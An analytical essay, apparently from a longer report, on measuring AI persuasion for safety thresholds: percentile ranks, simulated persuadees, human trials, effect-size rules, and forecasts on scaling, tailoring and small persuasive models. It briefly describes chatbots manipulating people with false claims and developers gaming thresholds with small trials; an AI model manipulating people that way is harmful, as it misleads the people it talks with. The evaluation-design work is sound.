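Ratings of how persuasive a text seems are a poor guide to which text persuades more, but even perfect ratings would be a problem for a threshold based on percentile rank, because rank doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose a company ranks its model against human writers, whose texts move readers by 5 percentage points (pp) on average with a standard deviation of 1 pp. A text at the 80th percentile then moves readers 5.8 pp and one at the 95th moves them 6.6 pp, so a model could climb 15 percentiles, and perhaps cross a threshold, by gaining 0.8 pp. Above the best writers, a model that moves readers 9 pp and one that moves them 12 pp get the same score, because both beat practically everybody.

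Ratings also can't distinguish manipulation from honest argument. In the contests, people's sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A test that asks users whether a chatbot misled them would therefore miss much of the harmful manipulation.

Some tests use a second model in place of the person being persuaded. This is fast and cheap, but the result depends on both models. If the simulated person's views shift twice as much as real people's do, a chatbot that moves people 6 pp will score 12 pp and may set off a false alarm. A company could correct for a constant error, but a new version of the simulated person may be easier or harder to persuade than the last. The score could then rise from one release to the next even if the persuader hadn't changed.

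A simulated person also reads every word and doesn't mind waiting. AI beat the debaters by writing a lot very quickly, so a test in which long messages take no effort to read and speed doesn't matter could easily misjudge its lead. The 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the contests would be a useful check. If a simulation ranked them roughly as the results from real participants did, including the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters, it would deserve some trust.

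Trials with people are the best of these methods, but their results can depend on the rules. If a company set its threshold at the level of an elite debater, the AI in the contests would be well above it when writing freely and level with the coached debaters when it had to write at their speed. A trial can also underestimate a model if nobody has tried hard to make it persuasive. As a general rule, OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do.

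Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models against "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and none was in the red zone. The report counts persuasion and manipulation as successful when they significantly shift the opinions of people or other models.

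If "significant" meant only statistically significant, a developer could make its model look safer by running a smaller trial, because small trials often miss real effects.

A threshold could avoid this by stating an effect size and requiring the developer to rule out an effect that large. Suppose the limit is 10 pp and a trial finds an effect of 5 pp. With 100 people per group, the interval reaches about 12 pp, so the developer has to treat the model as over the limit. With 5,000 per group, it reaches only 6 pp, and the model passes. Under this rule, a developer with a safe model has a reason to pay for a large trial. OpenAI already says it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were.

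### Which forecasts look better now

Forecasts that rely on scale alone look weaker than they did in 2024. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 pp, raising AI's effect in a conversation from the 12.9 pp of the contests to 20 pp through computation alone would require about 29,000 times as much of it (10^(7.1 / 1.59)). The rate comes from experiments other than the contests and may not hold over so large an increase, but it gives little support to the idea that scaling alone will soon produce a model that can convince almost anyone.

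Forecasts that AI will persuade people better by using their personal data also look weaker now, since tailoring added only about 0.4 percentage points in the largest experiments. Tailoring could still add more when a chatbot has talked with someone for years, and forecasts should allow for that possibility until somebody tests it.

There is now more reason to worry about small models trained to persuade. In the UK chatbot experiments, such training mattered more than model size. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the contests, doesn't allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with how much they changed people's views could be used to train persuasive models. OpenAI's policies can do little about small persuasive models built by others, because they apply only to OpenAI's own most advanced models.

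The contest researchers also predict who will benefit. Large companies, campaigns and states might gain most because they can afford the best systems. If everyone has access, power might go to the developers, who decide which positions their models can be used to promote. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Citizens might become better informed if AI's claims are more accurate than the advocacy they replace.

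The prediction about developers may be the easiest to check. Researchers could ask each company's model to argue both sides of many issues and compare how often it refuses, how accurate its claims are and how much it changes people's views. In election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots made less accurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, so equal access to a model doesn't guarantee equally good arguments for each side.
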